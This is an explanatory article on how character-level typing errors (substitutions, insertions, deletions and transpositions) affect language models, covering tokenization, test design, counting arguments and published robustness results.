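# Substitution, insertion and deletion: which character errors harm language models most

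## The edit types and how a typing-error test works

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, translate and sort documents, and the text they type in often contains errors. To measure the effect, researchers misspell some text on purpose, give it to a model, and count how many more answers go wrong than with clean text. The error may be a wrong letter, an extra letter, a missing letter, or two letters in the wrong order, and the aim is to find out which does the most harm.

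No type of error is the most harmful everywhere. The ranking depends on the task and on whether the tester picks errors at random or searches for damaging ones. Most of the experiments that test the types separately date from 2019 to 2021 and used models far smaller than today's. Newer tests often mix the types together, so they measure the harm from typing errors in general but not from each type.

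### Four edits on one word

Damerau (1964), in *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors*, described a program that treated any word missing from its dictionary as having at most one error: a wrong letter, a missing letter, an extra letter or a single transposition. Tests of language models still use these four edit types.

| Edit type | What happens | "development" becomes | Other names in papers |
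|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | One character replaces another | devekopment | replacement, flip, mistype |
| Insertion | An extra character enters the word | develfopment | add |
| Deletion | One character drops out | develoment | drop |
| Transposition | Two adjacent characters change places | develpoment | swap |

The substitution in the table is also a keyboard substitution, because k is next to l on an English keyboard. A tester who picks the new letter at random could just as easily produce "devezopment".

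Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field, found no agreed definition of a misspelling, and classification schemes with three to fourteen categories. Labels for single edits also vary. *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a study of how models build words from pieces, lists "develpoment" as a substitution of two characters, but most papers would call it a swap. Anyone comparing rankings across papers therefore has to check the examples as well as the column headings.

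Edit distance measures how far a misspelling is from the intended word by counting the fewest edits that turn one string into the other. In the simplest version, the Levenshtein distance, each insertion, deletion or substitution counts as 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of "intention" and "execution", which have a distance of 5 (one deletion, one insertion and three substitutions).

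Levenshtein distance has no operation for transpositions, so "develpoment" is at distance 2 from "development" (o becomes p, and p becomes o). A later variant, the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, counts a transposition as one edit, so the same misspelling is at distance 1. Levenshtein also proposed a version without substitutions, in which changing a letter takes a deletion and an insertion and so counts as two edits. These differences matter for any test meant to compare errors of equal size. For example, a limit of one edit per word excludes transpositions under the standard Levenshtein distance but allows them under Damerau–Levenshtein.

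### How a model reads a misspelled word

Most language models receive text as numbers rather than letters. Before the model runs, a fixed procedure called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, or a single character or byte.

Byte-pair encoding is the usual way to build a vocabulary, the list of possible tokens. Jurafsky and Martin demonstrate it on the six-word text "set new new renew reset renew". The procedure starts with single characters and finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often, which is n followed by e, four times. It joins them into a new token, "ne", and counts again. Next it joins "ne" and "w" into "new", then forms "re" at the start of words, and a few rounds later "renew" becomes a single token.

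The tokenizer applies these merges to new text in the order it learned them. Together, they turn "renew" into one token. Transposing the last two letters gives "renwe", where the n no longer comes before an e. The merges that build "new" therefore never start, and the word becomes four tokens instead of one: "re", "n", "w" and "e".

Real vocabularies are much larger, with 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and most English words are single tokens, but their misspellings usually split into several. *From Tokens to Words* gives "development" as one token and "develoment" as three, "de", "vel" and "oment". In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token, while "youneg", with an extra e, splits into "you" and "neg", and "you" is a word with a different meaning. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) explains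 that, in general, changing one character makes the tokenizer split the whole surrounding word again, so the effect extends well beyond that character.

There are exceptions in both directions. A tokenizer trained on web pages full of "teh" may well have a token for that misspelling, as *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out. An error can also do damage without splitting the word. *TokSuite* compares fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, and six of them failed a question about the number of days in a week when "week" was changed to "weak", although both spellings exist as tokens.

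Two other kinds of tokenizer come up often in this literature. WordPiece, which the BERT models of the late 2010s used, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it chooses the merge that makes the training text most probable instead of the most frequent pair. It marks a piece that continues a word with two hash signs. Byte-level input does away with merging. ByT5, a model of this kind, has a vocabulary of only 259 tokens and reads text one byte at a time, and an English letter takes up exactly one byte. A substitution therefore changes one token and leaves the rest alone, an insertion adds one, a deletion removes one, and a transposition reorders two. The price is a much longer sequence to process. (Byte-pair encoding, despite the name, is a different thing: in current models it usually starts from bytes too, but then merges them into longer tokens as above.)

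### The steps of a test

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its test procedure in enough detail to serve as an example. The study covered 18 openly available models and 12 languages, and one of its sample sentences is "Colorless green ideas smell furiously."

The tester first sets a typo rate, here the share of words to corrupt. At 40%, a five-word sentence receives two errors. Longer words attract more typos, so Zhao and colleagues choose words at random, weighting each by the square root of its length. "Colorless", with nine letters, gets a weight of 3, and "green", with five, gets about 2.2. "Colorless" therefore has a 24% chance of being drawn first, and "green" 18%. Each time a word receives an error, they halve its weight to spread the errors out.

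Next the tester picks a letter. This procedure never picks the first letter of a word and seldom picks the second, and the chance of being picked rises towards the end of the word. The tester then chooses the type of edit. Substitutions, deletions and transpositions each have a probability of 28.25%, and insertions have a probability of 15.25% because they are less common in records of human typing. A substitution replaces the letter with the one immediately to its left or right on the keyboard, and a transposition swaps two letters only if they are typed with different hands. For example, a substitution may turn "ideas" into "ideaa", and a transposition may turn "furiously" into "furioulsy".

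The model then answers both the clean and the corrupted version of the test set, and the tester compares the scores:

absolute drop = clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy

relative drop = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) ÷ clean accuracy

A model that falls from 80% to 72% has an absolute drop of 8 percentage points and a relative drop of 10%. For one model on one task the two measures always rank the edit types alike, since the clean accuracy is the same throughout. They can part ways once someone averages over tasks, as in this invented case:

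| | Clean | With substitutions | With deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 80% | 72% | 76% |
| Hard task | 40% | 38% | 35% |
| Mean absolute drop | | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Mean relative drop | | 7.5% | 8.75% |

On the same answers, substitutions look worse by one measure and deletions by the other. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. Zhao and colleagues report that at a 10% typo rate the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%, and they take this as a sign that larger models are more robust. In absolute terms, both lost a little over two points.

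Neither formula corrects for guessing. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random still scores about 25%, so the drop levels off well before accuracy reaches zero. Some studies don't use accuracy. Tao and colleagues, for instance, measure how much the model's next-token probabilities shift, which detects disturbances too small to change the answer.

Zhao and colleagues mix the four edit types, so their test measures one overall drop in performance and can't rank the types. Ranking them requires repeating the test for each edit type with everything else unchanged. *KOMBO* (2026), a study of Korean text, ran one series of tests with mixed errors at typo rates from 0 to 40% and another with a single edit type at a time.

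### Choices that can change the ranking

Holding everything else still is harder than it sounds, and papers differ on nearly every step.

Substitutions and insertions need a new letter and deletions do not, so a rule for choosing letters can affect only the first two. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) uses neighbouring keys for substitutions but makes insertions and deletions at random. If substitutions and insertions harm a model to different degrees in such a test, the cause could be the type of edit or the use of neighbouring keys. Keyboard layout can matter a lot. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same four operations without regard to the layout, one Gemma model scored 12.0 on school mathematics at a 70% typo rate, compared with 38.8 with realistic errors. They suspect that models have seen common human typos in their training text.

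Papers also differ in which letters can be edited. Some protect the first letter, some the first and the last, and some neither. The rule can also vary by edit type within a study. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) kept the first and last letters out of their transpositions, which left words of fewer than four letters unchanged, but they made a keyboard substitution in every word. Deleting a digit can change a maths problem. If 120 becomes 12, a model may solve the new problem correctly and still be marked wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore leave numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or as words.

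The amount of noise is easy to misread because tests measure it differently. Some place one error in a sentence, and others set a typo rate, which may count words or characters. Tao and colleagues replace each character with a given probability. At 10%, a five-letter word has a 59% chance of staying intact (0.9⁵), so about four in ten such words are damaged, some more than once. A typo rate of 10% of words damages one in ten. Two papers can therefore both report "10% noise" and differ by a factor of about four in the share of words damaged. High rates also make edit types harder to compare, because once most words are corrupt, the scores for all types may fall towards guessing level and the differences between them shrink.

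Tests also differ in which part of the prompt receives the errors. A prompt usually contains instructions and a question, and sometimes a few worked examples. Zhao and colleagues corrupt the test material, including any reading passage and answer options, but keep the instructions clean because a garbled instruction could change the task. A study that corrupts the whole prompt measures the effects of errors in the instructions and in the test material together.

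Choosing between random noise and a worst-case search can change a ranking of error types more than any other choice in the test. Random noise places errors without looking at the model. A worst-case search tries many errors on the same text, checks the model's response to each, and keeps the most harmful one. For example, suppose each question has 30 places where an error could fall. A transposition spoils the answer at one place in every question, while a deletion spoils it at 15 places, but only in one question out of five. With one randomly placed error per question, deletions would spoil 10% of the answers on average and transpositions about 3%. With a search that tries every place, transpositions would spoil all of the answers and deletions 20%.

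## What counting letters and tokens predicts

Some edit types allow far more errors than others, which gives a worst-case search more to choose from. The number of possible errors can be calculated from the length of a word and the size of the alphabet, without running a model. Counting the words that a given misspelling could have come from gives a rough idea of how hard the error is to undo. Insertions offer a worst-case search many possible errors, but each one could have come from relatively few words, so it should be easier to undo.

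### How many misspellings one edit can produce

With a 26-letter alphabet, substituting one letter in a word of n letters can produce 25n different strings, because each of the n letters can be replaced by any of 25 others.

A word of n letters has n + 1 gaps where a letter can be inserted, including the two ends. Any of 26 letters can go in each gap, which makes 26(n + 1) insertions, but some of them produce the same string. Adding a t to "beautiful" gives "beauttiful" whether the new t goes before or after the old one. Each letter of the word accounts for one such duplicate, so there are 26(n + 1) − n = 25n + 26 different strings. Pi and Zhang (2025), in *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls*, prove a general formula for any number of insertions, and it gives the same total for every word of the same length.

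The number of different results from one deletion does depend on the word. A word of n letters has at most n, but "apple" has only four because removing either p leaves "aple". Kulkarni and Kiyavash (2012), in *Non-asymptotic Upper Bounds for Deletion Correcting Codes*, give the rule that the number of different results equals the number of runs, where a run is an unbroken stretch of the same letter. The number of results from a transposition also depends on the word. There are n − 1 neighbouring pairs of letters, and swapping two identical letters changes nothing, so there are at most n − 1 results.

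"Beautiful" has nine letters and no double letters. A single substitution can turn it into 225 different strings, an insertion into 251, a deletion into 9 and a transposition into 8.

A program in *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* (Norvig, 2007) provides a check on the formulas. It generates every string one edit away from the typed word, and for the eight letters of "somthing" it finds 442. The formulas give 200 + 226 + 8 + 7 = 441. The extra string is "somthing" itself, because the program also replaces each letter with itself.

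This assumes that any letter can replace any other. If the new letter must come from the key immediately to the left or right of the original, "beautiful" has only 16 possible substitutions. A test that combines these keyboard substitutions with insertions of any letter therefore has about sixteen times as many possible insertions as substitutions, whereas the two counts are nearly equal when any letter can be substituted.

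### How many words a misspelling could have come from

A reader has to work backwards from the misspelling to the original word. Suppose the word has nine letters and the reader knows which type of edit produced the misspelling. After an insertion, the misspelling has ten letters and the reader must remove one, so there are at most 10 possible originals. After a substitution, any of the nine letters could be wrong and any of 25 others could be right, which gives 225 possible originals. After a deletion, the reader must add one letter to the remaining eight, which gives 25 × 8 + 26 = 226.

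| Edit type | Misspellings of an n-letter word | For "beautiful" | Possible originals of one misspelling | For a nine-letter original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 25n | 225 | 25n | 225 |
| Insertion | 25n + 26 | 251 | at most n + 1 | at most 10 |
| Deletion | at most n | 9 | 25n + 1 | 226 |
| Transposition | at most n − 1 | 8 | at most n − 1 | at most 8 |

A dictionary rules out nearly all of these possible originals because they are not words. Of the 442 strings one edit away from "somthing", only "something" and "soothing" appear in Norvig's list of 32,192 words. Of the 90,902 strings within two edits of "something", only four are on the list.

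Context usually resolves the remaining ambiguity. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, discuss the misspelling "acress", which is one edit away from six English words. It could be "actress" with a deletion, "cress" or "acres" with an insertion, "caress" with a transposition, or "access" or "across" with a substitution. Based on how common each word and each error is, "across" is slightly more likely than "actress". But the misspelling appears in the phrase "stellar and versatile acress whose", and "whose" is well over a hundred times as likely after "actress" as after "across". A language model has learnt from far more text than this simple method uses, so it should also be able to use context to identify the word, at least where the rest of the sentence is intact.

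Insertions can still do harm despite the small number of originals. Kulkarni and Kiyavash restate an older result about pairs of words of equal length: if one deletion in each can turn both into the same string, then so can one insertion in each, and vice versa. Deleting the vowel from "cat" and "cut" turns both into "ct", and adding the other word's vowel to each can turn both into "caut" or "cuat". Such matches are rarer with insertions. One of the three deletions in "cat" gives "ct", but only 2 of its 101 insertions give a string that could also have come from "cut". A random insertion will nearly always miss those two, but a worst-case search will try both.

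### Two opposed predictions

An attacker looks for the error that does the most damage. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, also use the word "beautiful". Some older models have a fixed list of whole words and replace everything else with a single "unknown word" token. Hundreds of misspellings of "beautiful" give such a model the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by trying more of them. A model that reads characters or pieces of words gets a different input each time. By this reasoning, Pruthi and colleagues consider insertions and keyboard substitutions a greater threat than deletions and transpositions, and they found the same order in their own searches.

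Their rules increase the imbalance. The first and last letters of a word stay unchanged, and substitutes come only from adjacent keys. Under those rules, "beautiful" has 201 possible insertions, 7 deletions and 6 transpositions. It has 13 possible substitutions if only keys in the same row count as adjacent, and about 30 if the rows above and below count too.

The opposite prediction comes from looking at what remains of the word after the error. An insertion keeps every original letter in the right order, so the reader only has to ignore the extra one. A deletion removes a letter, and a substitution also puts a wrong one in its place, which could mislead the reader. On this view, insertions should do little harm and substitutions might do the most. The counts give no reason to expect a difference between substitutions and deletions, since 225 and 226 possible originals are practically the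 same. Any difference has to come from how a model handles a wrong letter compared with a missing one.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested recovery directly by training small neural networks to restore misspelled film reviews in which nearly every word of four or more letters contained an error. Their most accurate network got 5.4 words in 100 wrong after transpositions, 6.4 after insertions, 7.6 after keyboard substitutions and 8.1 after deletions. The table would suggest the same order, but two things weaken the match. The network ignores the order of a word's inner letters, so it can't detect a transposition there. And After the Deadline, an open-source spell checker they ran on the same reviews, did worst on insertions, even though these should be easier to undo than deletions. It got 13.3 words in 100 wrong after insertions, 12.6 after deletions and about 7 after each of the other types.

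Good recovery also makes it less useful for an attacker to have many misspellings to choose from. Pruthi and colleagues define the sensitivity of a word-restoring network as the number of different outputs it gives for all the misspellings tried, divided by the number of misspellings. One of their networks replaced any word it could not identify with "a", and its sensitivity to insertions was 0.8%. At that rate, a word with 201 possible insertions would give the model behind the network only one or two different inputs.

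### What happens to the tokens

A letter count ignores where in a word an error falls, but the position affects how a tokenizer splits the word. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020), a study of typing errors in BERT, gives two examples of errors at the end of a word. "Robustness" is normally split into "robust" and "##ness", and adding an extra s keeps both tokens and adds a third, "##s". Replacing the last letter of "inspire" with a d gives "inspird", which is split into "ins", "##pi" and "##rd", none of which suggests the original word.

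BERT's tokenizer works through a word from left to right and at each step takes the longest vocabulary entry that fits. In "robustnesss", it takes "robust" before it reaches the extra letter. An edit after the first token leaves that token intact, unless the edit happens to complete a longer entry. In "inspird", however, the longest entry that fits the start is "ins".

Insertions have one small advantage. If a whole word is a single token, replacing or deleting any of its letters removes that token. Adding a letter at the end usually doesn't, because the string still begins with the complete word. Sun and colleagues use this effect to explain why insertions did the least harm in their tests, giving "apple" and "applee" as an example. It can explain only part of the difference. If an insertion is equally likely to fall in any gap, it lands after the last letter one time in six for "apple"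 and one time in ten for "beautiful". Tests that keep the last letter in place never insert anything after it.

Byte-pair encoding doesn't simply work from left to right, so an edit in the middle of a word can also change how the beginning splits. *From Tokens to Words*, the source of the three-way split of "develoment", gives two more misspellings of the single-token word "development":

| Misspelling | Edit type | Tokens |
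|---|---|---|
| develoment | Deletion | de, vel, oment |
| develfopment | Insertion | dev, elf, op, ment |
| develpoment | Transposition | de, vel, p, oment |

"Develfopment" contains every letter of "development" in order, but one of its tokens is "elf", an unrelated English word. Tokenization may therefore remove the advantage that insertions have by letter count. One example isn't enough to establish how often this happens. Tao and colleagues measured token disruption across whole texts, but their character errors were mainly substitutions.

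Models that read single letters avoid these splits, but insertions and deletions change the length of a word and the distances between its letters, as Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) point out in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. In "wxhale", four of the five letters of "whale" are one place too late, while in "whalz" the four remaining letters are in their original places. A model that has learnt to recognise short sequences of letters may therefore cope better with a substitution than with an insertion, although the insertion has far fewer possible originals.

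### What experiments should find

The attacker's argument and the reader's argument can both be right, because they apply to different tests. In an invented example, a random insertion in "beautiful" spoils a model's answer 0.5% of the time and a random deletion does so 2% of the time. If each misspelling independently has probability p of spoiling the answer, a search through k misspellings finds at least one that does with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

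| | Chance that one random error spoils the answer | Misspellings to try | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.5% | 251 | 72% |
| Deletion | 2% | 9 | 17% |

Deletions are four times as harmful in a random test, and insertions are about four times as harmful in a search.

Independence is a strong assumption, because an extra q and an extra z in the same gap may have much the same effect. If only the position of the insertion mattered, the 251 strings would amount to 10 attempts, the search would succeed about 5% of the time, and deletions would come out ahead in both tests. The case for insertions as the attacker's best choice therefore depends on different letters in the same place having different effects, which an experiment can check.

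For random noise, the number of possible originals predicts that substitutions and deletions reduce accuracy most, by similar amounts, and that insertions and transpositions reduce it less. Keyboard substitutions should do less harm than unrestricted ones if the model has learned which keys are adjacent, because it then has far fewer originals to consider. If random insertions did the most harm, the number of possible originals could not be the main cause.

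For a worst-case search, the counts of possible misspellings predict that insertions and free substitutions do the most damage, by similar amounts. Keyboard substitutions should come next, followed by deletions and transpositions. The gap between error types should narrow in longer texts. Ten words like "beautiful" offer 90 possible deletions, and if each has a 2% chance of success, at least one succeeds 84% of the time, which leaves little room for insertions to do better.

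### What the counts leave out

Some typing errors are far more common than others. In the figures that Jurafsky and Martin use for the misspelling "acress", a writer is about 560 times as likely to drop a t after a c as to type r for c. The word that needs the fewest edits is not always the most likely one. "Adres" is one edit from "acres" and two from "address", but Norvig argues that "address" is the better guess because people often type a double letter only once. A model that has learnt these habits has far fewer than 226 serious candidates after a typical human deletion, but the same knowledge may be of little use after a random one.

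Training also affects how much errors harm a model. Karpukhin and colleagues translated German into English with a model that reads letters, and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Replacing each word with a recorded human misspelling, where one existed, cut the score from 34.2 to 12.5. A second model, trained on text with random errors of all four types, scored 23.3 on the same misspelled input, although the number of possible originals was the same for both models. Training on deletions alone raised the score from 12.5 to 17.4, while training on substitutions alone lowered it slightly, to 12.0.

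Finally, an edit may produce a real word. Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates that this is true of 25% to 40% of spelling errors, and their examples include all four edit types: insertion ("thew" for "the"), deletion ("an" for "and"), substitution ("be" for "by") and transposition ("minuets" for "minutes"). Checking words against a dictionary doesn't catch these errors. An insertion keeps every original letter, but that doesn't help if "later" has become "latter". Having few possible errors doesn't protect a word much either, since "minuets" is one of only six transpositions of "minutes".

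## Random errors in fine-tuned models: the ranking changes with the task

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, tested random errors of each edit type separately on five tasks. On average, deletions and substitutions did the most harm, as expected from the number of possible originals. But the differences were small, and which of the two was worse depended on the task.

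### Four models, five tasks, one error

The models date from 2018 and 2019. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet are transformers, networks in which each token can draw information directly from the other tokens. Current large language models are transformers too, but these three have only about 340 million parameters each, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. ELMo is an older kind of network with 93.6 million parameters. It builds each word from its letters instead of from word pieces.

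All four models first learned from large amounts of general text. Moradi and Samwald then fine-tuned them, training a copy of each on labelled examples of a single task. These examples were clean text, so any misspellings in the models' training came from the general text.

Question classification sorts questions into 50 types, such as questions that ask for a distance. Sentiment analysis judges how favourable film reviews are. Entity recognition marks the names of people, organisations and places in news stories. Sentence similarity rates how close two sentences are in meaning, and question answering finds the Wikipedia sentence that answers a question. Sentiment analysis is scored by accuracy, sentence similarity by correlation with human ratings, and the other three tasks by F1, which falls with both wrong and missed answers. An average over the five tasks therefore mixes different measures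 and is only a rough guide.

Each test text received at most one error, in a randomly chosen word. The rules for placing it differ by edit type:

| Edit type | New letter | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Any | Never first or last, words of three letters or more |
| Deletion | None | Never first or last, words of three letters or more |
| Substitution | Neighbouring key | Anywhere |
| Transposition | None | Any adjacent pair |

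These rules make the comparison uneven. In "who", a deletion can remove only the h, while a substitution can also change the w or the o. Substitutions can turn "in" into "on", but deletions and insertions are never applied to words that short. These differences could raise or lower substitutions in the ranking, since errors in first letters may be especially harmful and errors in words like "of" may hardly matter.

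Moradi and Samwald also asked 20 people to compare altered texts with the originals. The sample covered all the character-level errors and three kinds of word-level change, with one to three changes per text. On average, the participants judged that 94% of the altered texts were understandable and had kept their meaning, so lost meaning can explain only part of the performance drops below.

### The scores by task

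These are averages for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, calculated from Moradi and Samwald's results:

| Task | Clean | Insertion | Deletion | Keyboard substitution | Transposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question classification | 91.8 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| Sentiment | 93.1 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 75.5 | 76.1 |
| Entity recognition | 92.9 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 81.5 | 82.8 |
| Sentence similarity | 83.2 | 73.2 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 74.7 |
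| Question answering | 93.3 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| Mean | 90.9 | 79.4 | 77.8 | 77.7 | 78.4 |

Over all five tasks, deletions and substitutions do the most harm, each lowering scores by about 13 points. Transpositions lower them by 12.5 points and insertions by 11.5. Substitutions do more harm than deletions in question classification and sentiment analysis, but less in the other three tasks.

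The means fall in the predicted order, but their sizes don't fit the prediction well. A deletion leaves far more possible originals than an insertion does, yet their means differ by only 1.6 points. Keyboard substitutions should also have done less harm than deletions to a model that has learned which keys are adjacent, but they didn't.

Moradi and Samwald tested doubled letters, as in "heartts", separately from random insertions, and the mean score was 79.4 for both. This result doesn't fit either, because doubled letters should be the easiest errors to undo. A reader who knows that a letter has been doubled needs to consider only the double letters in the word. Doubled letters did less harm than random insertions in question classification and sentiment analysis, but about two points more in entity recognition and question answering.

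ELMo lost less than the transformers with every edit type: 6.8 points with insertions, 8.1 with deletions, 8.2 with transpositions and 9.7 with substitutions. Moradi and Samwald suggest that reading words letter by letter helped it. ELMo lost more with substitutions than with insertions, although Karpukhin and colleagues' point about shifted letters would suggest the opposite. The rules for placing errors may have contributed, because substitutions could change a word's first letter, while insertions left it in place.

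### How firm the differences are

A different set of test questions would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so at 77% accuracy on 500 questions it is 1.9 points. The next table gives approximate standard errors for single scores. Sentence similarity is scored as a correlation r, so its standard error is (1 − r²)/√(n − 1).

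| Task | Test items | Standard error of one score | Deletion score minus substitution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question classification | 500 | 1.9 | +1.5 |
| Sentiment | 2,210 | 0.9 | +1.5 |
| Entity recognition | 3,453 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Sentence similarity | 1,379 | 1.3 | −1.2 |
| Question answering | 630 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 1.4 times that of one score. Given that error, any of the five differences taken alone could easily be due to chance.

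This is too strict, because Moradi and Samwald applied every edit type to the same test questions. A question that the model gets wrong with both edit types doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, a model gets 350 right with both types, 80 wrong with both, 40 right only with deletions and 30 right only with substitutions. It scores 78% with deletions and 76% with substitutions. The standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 if each edit type had been tested on a separate set of questions. Calculating this standard error for the real data would require the model's results on individual questions, but the paper reports only totals.

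Within each task, the ranking was also similar across models. Substitutions gave lower scores than deletions for all four models in question classification and sentiment analysis, though for BERT the difference was only 0.1 points in each. Deletions gave the lower score in 11 of the 12 comparisons on the other tasks, the exception being ELMo in question answering. This agreement is weaker evidence if the four models were tested on the same corrupted texts, since an unusually harmful set of deletions would then have lowered all their scores.

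Across the five tasks, models score on average about 1.7 points higher with insertions than with deletions and substitutions, with a rough standard error of 0.7 even if the scores were independent. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain why insertions did less harm in this test. It is less certain that the order of substitutions and deletions changes with the task. Substitutions are worse by an average of 1.5 points in two tasks and deletions by 0.9 in the other three, a contrast of 2.4 points with a rough standard error of 1.8. Grouping the tasks after seeing the results also makes this contrast look stronger than it is.

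Moradi and Samwald fine-tuned each model five times, found no statistically significant difference between the runs, and reported the first. Results can also vary by chance with where the error falls in each text. A tester can measure this variation by drawing the errors several times, and can reduce it by putting each type of edit at the same place in the same word. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), a study of training methods, partly controls for this variation by corrupting its test text once and giving every model the same examples.

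### Why the first error costs so much

Moradi and Samwald also tried up to four errors per text. They report these results as an average over seven kinds of character-level noise: the four edit types, doubled letters, changes of capital letters and common misspellings. In the same year, Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, ran the same kinds of noise on four medical tasks, using versions of BERT, XLNet and ELMo trained on hospital notes. The mean drops for the transformers in the two studies, in points, were:

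| Errors per text, at most | Five general tasks | Four clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |

On the general tasks, the first error lowers the score by 13.9 points, and the next three together lower it by only 3.7 more. If each error had independently made the same share of the remaining correct answers wrong, four errors would have lowered the score by about 44 points.

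One possible explanation is that some texts are more fragile than others. If a model only narrowly favors the right answer, one error may change its answer, while a clear case can withstand several. Suppose that 15% of texts fail after any error at all and the rest never fail. The first error then causes the entire drop in accuracy. But this requires the position of the error to matter very little. In "How many hearts does an octopus have?", an error in "does" should be less harmful than one in "many", and a second or third error would be another chance to hit the important word. The drop should then grow more steadily, as it does in the clinical tests.

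The average drop for one error is high partly because it includes common misspellings, which lowered the transformers' scores by about 24 points even at the lowest setting. This isn't the main reason, because the four edit types on their own still lowered scores by 11 to 13 points. A general fault in the preparation of the test texts is also unlikely, because repeating a whole word lowered BERT's score in question classification by only 1.1 points.

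Other studies found that a few errors did less damage. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) tested natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One keyboard substitution or transposition in the second sentence lowered RoBERTa's score on the main test set by 4.7 points, XLNet's by 5.7 and BERT's by 6.5.

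Sun and Jiang (2019), in *Contextual Text Denoising with Masked Language Models*, corrupted a fifth of the words in a test of whether two sentences mean the same, and RoBERTa's F1 score fell only from 84.3 to 81.9. They used all four edit types in equal shares and reported the results together, so we can't rank the types from their figures. Their main aim was to repair misspellings. They hid each word in turn, had BERT propose about 3,000 candidates that suited the context, and kept the one with the smallest edit distance from the word as typed. Random errors had cut an older inference model's accuracy from 84% to 75%, and the repair raised it to 81%. The context evidently contained enough information to undo much of the damage, though the inference model had not used it.

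These studies used different tasks, so they don't directly contradict Moradi and Samwald's figures, but they suggest that losing more than 10 points from one typing error is at the high end for models of this generation.

### Possible reasons for the task pattern

Moradi and Samwald do not explain why substitutions are worse on some tasks and deletions on others. The explanations here are hypotheses.

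In question classification and sentiment analysis, a few words often decide the answer. For example, "who" indicates a person and "how many" indicates a number. In this test, only substitutions and transpositions can change a word's first letter, so they can damage these short words in more ways than deletions can. They also give the lowest scores on both tasks. If the first-letter rule explains those scores, the ranking comes from the test's design and should change when every type of edit is allowed at the same positions.

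Entity recognition often involves unfamiliar names, for which the letters are important evidence. An insertion keeps all the original letters, while a deletion or substitution loses one. The scores fit this explanation. Insertions lower the score by 3.0 points less than deletions, the clearest difference in the table, while deletions and substitutions are only 0.6 points apart.

Sentence similarity and question answering both require comparing two texts. A misspelled word may no longer match the same word in the other text, and a transposition may preserve more of the match than a deletion because it keeps all the letters. That would explain the scores for transpositions in sentence similarity, but insertions also keep all the letters, and they did no better than substitutions on that task.

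The clinical tests give mixed support. They share two tasks with the general tests, sentence similarity and entity recognition. Deletions were again worse than substitutions in sentence similarity, by 1.0 points for the two transformers, but the order reversed in entity recognition, where substitutions were worse by 0.5 points. Across all four clinical tasks, insertions again did the least harm, with a mean score of 73.8, and the other three error types had nearly the same scores, from 73.2 to 73.3.

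The type of task doesn't predict the total damage either. Sentence similarity suffered least among the five general tasks but most among the four clinical ones. Moradi and colleagues suggest that even a small change in a sentence's numerical representation shifts its similarity score, but that should have been true of the general sentences too. In Moradi and Samwald's test, sentiment analysis suffered more than question answering, whereas Sun and colleagues found BERT much more vulnerable to errors in question answering. The texts themselves, and where the errors fall in them, may matter as much as the type of task.

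### Insertions and deletions in other tests

A larger experiment also found that deletions did the most harm in question answering. Saadat, Asad and Ishmam (2024), in *Contextual Breach*, tested five transformers on 30,000 questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. They corrupted only the passage, at five levels of severity. The mildest level had one error for every five words in a sentence, and the highest had as many errors as words.

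The score measures how similar the model's answer is to the correct one, with a maximum of 1. The mean for the five models was 0.939 on clean text. At the mildest level of errors, it fell to 0.867 with deletions, 0.875 with insertions and 0.873 with a mixture of keyboard substitutions and transpositions. Deletions gave the lowest or joint lowest score for every model. At the highest level, the means were 0.690 for deletions, 0.704 for insertions and 0.703 for the mixture.

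With so many questions, sampling error is a smaller concern than in Moradi and Samwald's test, but the scoring is a problem. The models copy their answers from the corrupted passage. When the correct answer was "high voltage", a model that found the right place returned "hg voltag" and lost points for the missing letters. An answer with extra letters may score as more similar to the correct one than an answer with missing letters, so insertions could look less harmful even when the model finds the right place equally often. Scores as high as 0.999 on uncorrupted passages also suggest that some of the models were trained on these questions.

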